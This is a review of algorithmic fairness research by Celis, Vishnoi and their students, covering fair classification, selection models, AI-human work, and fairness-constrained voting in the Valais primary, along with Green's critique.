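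Wrong group labels are harder to handle when the errors aren't random, as when people misreport their group on purpose or software repeatedly mislabels the same kinds of people. In *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations*, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2021) therefore let an adversary change any labels in the training data, up to a known fraction η. Their classifier's accuracy is within 2η of the best fair classifier's, and its shortfall in fairness grows at most in proportion to η. They proved that no method can do much better. In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) studied wrong labels in rankings, including under limits that give more weight to the top places. They showed that rounding the output of existing fair-ranking algorithms is not enough to solve the problem.

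### Where the bias comes from

The single number β measures how much evaluators underrate a group, but not why they do. In *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023), Celis, Kumar and colleagues derived the distribution of observed scores from the evaluator's aversion to risk and the trade-off between the information gathered about a candidate and the resources this takes. If either differs between groups, the groups' scores can differ even when their true values do not. The researchers fitted the model to real datasets and used it to compare interventions. With an explanation of this kind, an institution might give evaluators more time or better information instead of setting a minimum share.

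*Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (2024) studies several institutions that fill their places from one pool of candidates, who have their own preferences among the institutions. It compares limits at each institution, limits on each group, and no limits, and includes a simulation with the 2009 exam scores. The type of limit matters because a system could admit the right number of women overall and still send most of them to the least popular institutions.

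### Effort and expected reward

*Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) models selection without a biased evaluator. In the model, the institution measures everyone's merit correctly and applies the same standard to all, but one group is still underrepresented because its members expect to benefit less from being selected. For example, a woman who expects to earn less than a man with the same degree has less reason to spend years preparing for an entrance exam. The researchers add that large language models may strengthen such expectations, citing evidence that the models give different job and salary advice to equally qualified people from different groups.

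In the simplest version, merit depends only on effort. Each candidate values a place at v and chooses an effort e. A successful candidate gains v − e, and an unsuccessful one loses e. Values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the advantaged group, and between 0 and ρ in the disadvantaged group. If ρ is 0.9, the disadvantaged group values a place 10% less on average.

The best effort for one candidate depends on what the others do. The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no candidate can gain by changing their own effort alone. They proved that in a very large population there is one equilibrium, with a threshold t. Everyone whose value is at least t makes an effort of exactly t, and everyone else makes none. More effort than t would be wasted, and less would not win a place. The threshold is the same for both groups, because if one group worked harder than the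 other, its members could cut back to just above the other group's level and still get in. When some members of both groups compete, t is the solution of:

(1 − α)(1 − t) + α(1 − t/ρ) = c.

Here α is the disadvantaged group's share of the candidates and c is the fraction the institution selects. The left side is the fraction of candidates who value a place enough to compete.

If each group has 1,000 members, there are 200 places and ρ is 0.9, the threshold is about 0.853. In the advantaged group, 147 people value a place at least that much, compared with 53 in the disadvantaged group. A 10% difference in perceived value therefore makes the disadvantaged group's selection rate 64% lower than the advantaged group's. If ρ is 0.8 or less, nobody in the disadvantaged group competes. With 1,000 places and a ρ of 0.9, 526 people in the advantaged group and 474 in the disadvantaged group meet the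 threshold. The difference is larger when places are scarce because the threshold is then close to the highest values in the disadvantaged group.

Celis and colleagues applied the model to JEE Advanced 2024, the current entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. In that exam, 28.9% of the 139,180 male candidates qualified, compared with 19.4% of the 41,020 female candidates. The model reproduces this gap if ρ is about 0.88, which would mean women value a place 12% less than men do.

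The researchers calculated ρ from the gap and did not measure what candidates expected, so that figure is not evidence for the explanation. Unequal schooling could produce the same results. In 2020 the group had made that assumption about the same institutes' 2009 exam, treating women's scores as too low for their ability. In the 2025 model, the scores are accurate and the lost merit is effort that women never made. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need data on candidates' expectations and preparation, or on how admitted students perform later. The direction of the effect can also vary. Celis and colleagues note that a disadvantaged group may value a place more when its members have few alternatives, as can happen in education, housing and credit.

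In the model, an institution has two main remedies. It can admit more people, which lowers the threshold and therefore the average merit of those selected, or it can pay to raise the value of a place for the disadvantaged group, for example through childcare or flexible work. For the 2024 exam, admitting more people was cheaper for target ratios of selection rates up to 0.92, and raising the value was cheaper above that. This result depends on a cost formula the researchers chose for illustration.

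A third option is to fill a separate set of places from each group, which amounts to a fairness constraint with equal selection rates. In the example with 200 places and a ρ of 0.9, advantaged candidates would then need an effort of 0.9 and disadvantaged candidates 0.81. The average effort of those selected would be 0.855, slightly above the 0.853 of the open competition, because the advantaged candidates would have to work harder for fewer places. With a ρ of 0.5, however, separate places would lower the average from 0.8 to 0.675.

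## To 2026: The students and postdocs, and what others took up

Celis and Vishnoi wrote most of these papers with students and postdocs. Vijay Keswani, Anay Mehrotra and Lingxiao Huang each worked on several of the group's subjects, which included image summaries, classifiers, advertising and biased scores. All three have since moved to other universities.

### Students and postdocs

Keswani began a doctorate in computer science at EPFL in 2017, moved to Yale in 2019 and finished there in 2023 with Celis as adviser, according to Keswani's CV. The dissertation, *Algorithmic Decision-Making with Stakeholder Participation*, is about ways to involve users and experts in an algorithm's decisions. In one related paper, a classifier handles the cases it is confident about and learns which of several human experts to send the rest to.

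Another project returned to image searches. The 2016 summaries needed a correct gender label for every picture. Keswani and Celis found a way to use a small set of labelled examples to estimate how skewed an unlabelled collection is. Keswani then helped build this method into Imaginaries, a Firefox plugin that measures the skew in Google Image results.

According to Keswani's website, Keswani then became a postdoc at Duke University, working with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Jana Schaich Borg there and with Vincent Conitzer and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon. Part of their work is on how to find out what people consider morally right, so that developers can train AI systems to act on it. In a 2024 working paper, the five examine active learning, in which a program picks each new question based on the earlier answers. This can greatly reduce the number of questions needed, but they draw on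 moral psychology to point out possible problems, which could carry over into any AI system trained on the answers. For instance, if the order of the dilemmas affects a person's answers, the program's choice of questions will influence what it learns.

Mehrotra co-wrote the papers on advertising, biased rankings and deliberately altered labels, but his doctoral advisers at Yale were Amin Karbasi and Manolis Zampetakis. Stanford University's *Anay Mehrotra* describes him as a postdoctoral fellow who works on machine learning with missing or selectively observed data, and lists AI safety among his interests. He had already worked on selective observation in a 2024 paper with Keswani and Celis. For example, a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so if it wrongly rejects a whole group, it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Their method deliberately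 approves some people from minority groups to collect that evidence.

Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the news-feed algorithm, went on to a doctorate at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The two wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024), a book about exaggerated claims for AI, and have argued that governments should treat AI as a "normal technology" whose effects on society take decades to unfold.

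Huang worked with Celis and Vishnoi at EPFL and was at Nanjing University by 2025. Much of his research concerns coresets, small weighted samples that stand in for a large dataset. *Lingxiao Huang*, a publication list on csauthors.net, includes a 2019 paper on coresets for clustering under fairness constraints. He has also kept writing with the group. A 2023 paper by Niclas Boehmer, Celis, Huang, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, listed in dblp, combines two of the group's subjects, elections and biased evaluators, by studying how well limits on groups work when a committee is chosen from several biased rankings.

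### AI and human work

The collaboration has since widened beyond fairness. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*, Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025) asked when a person and an AI system can do a job better together than either could alone.

In their model, a job consists of tasks, and each task requires skills. Every skill has a decision part and an action part. To fix a bug, for example, a programmer works out the cause (a decision) and then writes the repair (an action). Common measures of performance, such as the number of bugs fixed in a week, mix the two.

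Each part of a skill has a difficulty s between 0 and 1. In one simple version of the model, a worker's average performance on it is:

1 − (1 − a)s, where a is the worker's ability.

An ability of 1 means perfect performance at any difficulty. Each worker has one ability for decisions, a₁, and another for actions, a₂. Performance varies randomly around the average. The error on each part is the shortfall from 1. The job succeeds if the overall error stays below a fixed limit.

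Suppose that the overall error is a plain average and that both decisions and actions have an average difficulty of 0.5. The expected error is then (2 − a₁ − a₂)/4. If the job tolerates an error of 0.25, the following person and AI system would each be expected to fail alone and succeed together:

| Worker | Decision ability | Action ability | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.275 |
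| AI system | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.275 |
| Person decides, AI acts | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.200 |

The main theorem describes how sharply a worker's chance of success rises with ability. When a job draws on many skills, the random variations largely cancel out, so the actual error is close to the expected one. Around the required ability, a small increase therefore takes a worker from almost certain failure to almost certain success. In this version of the model, the range of abilities over which this happens shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of skills. In a simulation with 20 skills, raising decision ability from 0.492 to 0.513 increased the chance of success from 20% to 80%. A small bias against a worker near the threshold can therefore lead an employer to expect almost certain failure.

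Celis and colleagues used the model to explain a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied customer service agents with an AI assistant. The less skilled agents gained most, resolving up to 36% more cases per hour, which narrowed the gap with their more skilled colleagues. In the model, this happens when two people make equally good decisions but differ in how well they carry them out, and the AI takes over carrying them out. A difference in decision ability would remain, so the explanation depends on which ability the agents differ in.

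The test on real data gives the theory only limited support. Celis and colleagues took the skills and tasks of a computer programmer from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and estimated abilities from BIG-bench Lite, a set of tests taken by both people and AI models. The AI model was PaLM, which Google released in 2022 and is far behind current systems. PaLM also scored below the human at every level of difficulty, with a fitted average of 1 − 0.92s at difficulty s, compared with 1 − 0.78s for the human. According to the theory, that human would gain nothing from PaLM's help.

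The experiment on combining workers therefore depended on an invented AI system that made weaker decisions than the human but had the same action ability at every difficulty. When that ability was between 0.78 and 0.82, the combination almost always succeeded, while neither worker alone succeeded more than 60% of the time. The calculation assumes that the handover between person and machine introduces no errors. Real teams do less well. A review of 106 experiments, which Celis and colleagues cite, found that working together helped people and AI create content but not make decisions.

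Celis and colleagues conclude that AI tools add to human expertise instead of replacing it, but this does not follow from the theorems. If an AI system is better than a human at both decisions and actions, the best worker in the model is the AI system alone.

### Limits in elections

The group's clearest influence outside computer science came from *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and Vishnoi, 2017), a paper on elections that fill several places at once, such as those for a parliament or a prize committee. A voting rule gives every possible committee a score, and their method looks for a high-scoring committee that meets limits on how many seats each group of candidates gets.

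How hard this is depends on the rule. Under the simplest one, a committee's score is the total number of votes for its members. Other rules score a committee by whether each voter likes at least one member. An airline choosing films for a flight might use such a rule, because a passenger needs only one good film. A second thriller adds little if the first already satisfies everyone who likes thrillers. Mathematicians call these diminishing returns submodularity.

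For rules with diminishing returns, finding the best committee is generally impractical even without limits. Celis and colleagues gave a fast method that achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score when each candidate belongs to only one group. No fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. If candidates can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any committee meets all the limits is NP-hard, as it is for rankings. One way to avoid this problem is to loosen the limits. If each group's share of the seats may differ from its share of the candidates by up to five percentage points, a committee picked at random is likely to be acceptable.

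### The primary in Valais

Appel Citoyen, a political movement of independent citizens in the Swiss canton of Valais, used the method to choose its 96 candidates for an assembly that would draft a constitution. It held primaries in eight districts. Evéquoz, Rochel and colleagues, including Keswani and Celis, describe the case in *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections* (2022).

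The primary had two rounds. In the first, voters chose the rules for the makeup of the candidate lists. The movement's board proposed equal numbers of men and women, minimum shares for three age groups, and reserved places for municipalities according to their population. Of the 347 people who voted, between 70% and 77% supported each rule. Then 151 people stood as candidates, 74 of them women. Three months after the first vote, 1,308 people voted for the candidates they preferred, without having to balance their own ballots. For each district, a computer then found the list with the most votes among those that obeyed the rules.

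The 96 winners were 48 men and 48 women. Of these, 27 were aged 18 to 30 and 15 were over 65. They came from 40 of the 63 municipalities in those districts. The selection problem is hard in theory when each candidate belongs to three groups, as here, but standard software can solve problems of this size in seconds.

The two rounds were a way to let voters set the limits themselves, but in practice voters had only partial control. The board chose the three rules and their numbers, and voters could only say yes or no to each. At least 961 of the 1,308 people who voted for candidates had not voted on the rules.

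Evéquoz and colleagues give detailed results for the district of Monthey, where 28 candidates competed for 17 places and the rules lowered the vote total more than in any other district. They report the vote totals with no rules and with all three. The two totals in between can be calculated from the votes for each candidate.

| Rules applied | Votes for the winning list | Women | People over 65 |
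|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,507 | 9 or 10 | 2 |
| Gender | 1,507 | 9 | 2 |
| Gender and region | 1,488 | 9 | 2 |
| Gender, region and age | 1,440 | 9 | 4 |

The gender rule only broke a tie in Monthey, where a man and a woman each had 56 votes and the last place went to the man. Most of the departures from the order of votes came from the age rule. The general version required at least 10% of those elected to be over 65, which would mean two people out of 17, but the limits published for Monthey required four. Only four people over 65 stood, so all of them were certain to win. One got a place with 27 votes, while a younger man with 64 votes did not.

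Across the eight districts, 31 of the 96 places went to candidates who were certain to win before anyone voted, because their group had no more candidates than the rules required. In four districts, the rules did not change the number of votes for the winning list.

The rules may have mattered more before the vote, by encouraging people to stand. One woman wrote in a newspaper that she stood because the system gave women a real chance of a place on the list. Evéquoz and colleagues say that other candidates gave similar reasons. But they had no comparable primary without the rules, so they can't tell how many women would have stood anyway.

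One local commentator complained that a robot had chosen the candidates. Evéquoz and colleagues reply that voters chose the rules and the people, and the computer only combined those decisions. The organisers published the anonymous ballots and the counting program so that others could check the result. They also found that losing candidates wanted to be told in plain words why they had lost, for example that the list still needed a man and a woman from one region. Two of the study's authors sat on the movement's board, so the study is not an independent evaluation.

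### Other uses, and Green's criticism

Programmers can also use the group's classification algorithm without writing it themselves, because IBM's AI Fairness 360, a free collection of fairness software, includes it as MetaFairClassifier. We can't infer from this how many organisations rely on it. Influence is even harder to establish where others use similar ideas. Evéquoz and colleagues mention parallels with a method for ranking job candidates at LinkedIn, for example, but two teams can independently come up with the idea of setting minimum numbers for each group of candidates.

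Ben Green, who teaches information and public policy at the University of Michigan, doubts that such tools should be judged by their mathematics at all. In *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*, Green (2026) introduces a book arguing that algorithms should be judged by their effects in practice. The book criticises how data scientists in general work and train, and is not specifically a response to Celis and Vishnoi.

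Green's argument grew out of experience. In Hendrix's interview *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (2026), Green describes building a model for Memphis to predict which properties needed investment. The web platform stopped working soon after the handover because the city lacked the staff to maintain it, and the city also had no money to repair or demolish the houses. Green also worked on an algorithm meant to help prevent gun violence, then saw police departments use similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them. Later research added to Green's doubts by showing that a tool can pass every test of accuracy and fairness and still fail because the people using it misunderstand its advice or do not want it.

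Narayanan, Kapoor's former adviser, takes a similar view in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). He argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best vaguely connected to what happens to people, and that critics should examine the organisations that use the algorithm.

This objection applies to much of the group's work. The tests on news feeds, loans and advertising used stored data, so nobody received a different loan or saw a different job advertisement. A bank could also satisfy a limit on approval rates by offering one group worse loans, because the limit does not cover loan terms.

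Valais is a better answer, because there the limit applied directly to the outcome people cared about. The rule required 48 women on the lists and the lists included 48, with no official in between who could ignore or misread a prediction. The organisers also had to handle practical matters that Green emphasises, such as recruiting candidates and explaining the count to those who lost. By Green's standard, though, the study ends too early. A balanced list is meant to produce a more representative assembly, and the study does not report how many of the movement's women won seats in the general election or what they did in the assembly.

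Keswani's research addresses another part of the criticism, the role of the people around an algorithm. When a classifier sends difficult cases to experts, human judgement becomes part of the system, and Keswani, Celis and two colleagues have studied how to train such a system when the experts are biased. Involving people does not remove the need to check results in use. Experts can be wrong, and the work at Duke suggests that even a careful series of questions may give a distorted picture of what people want.
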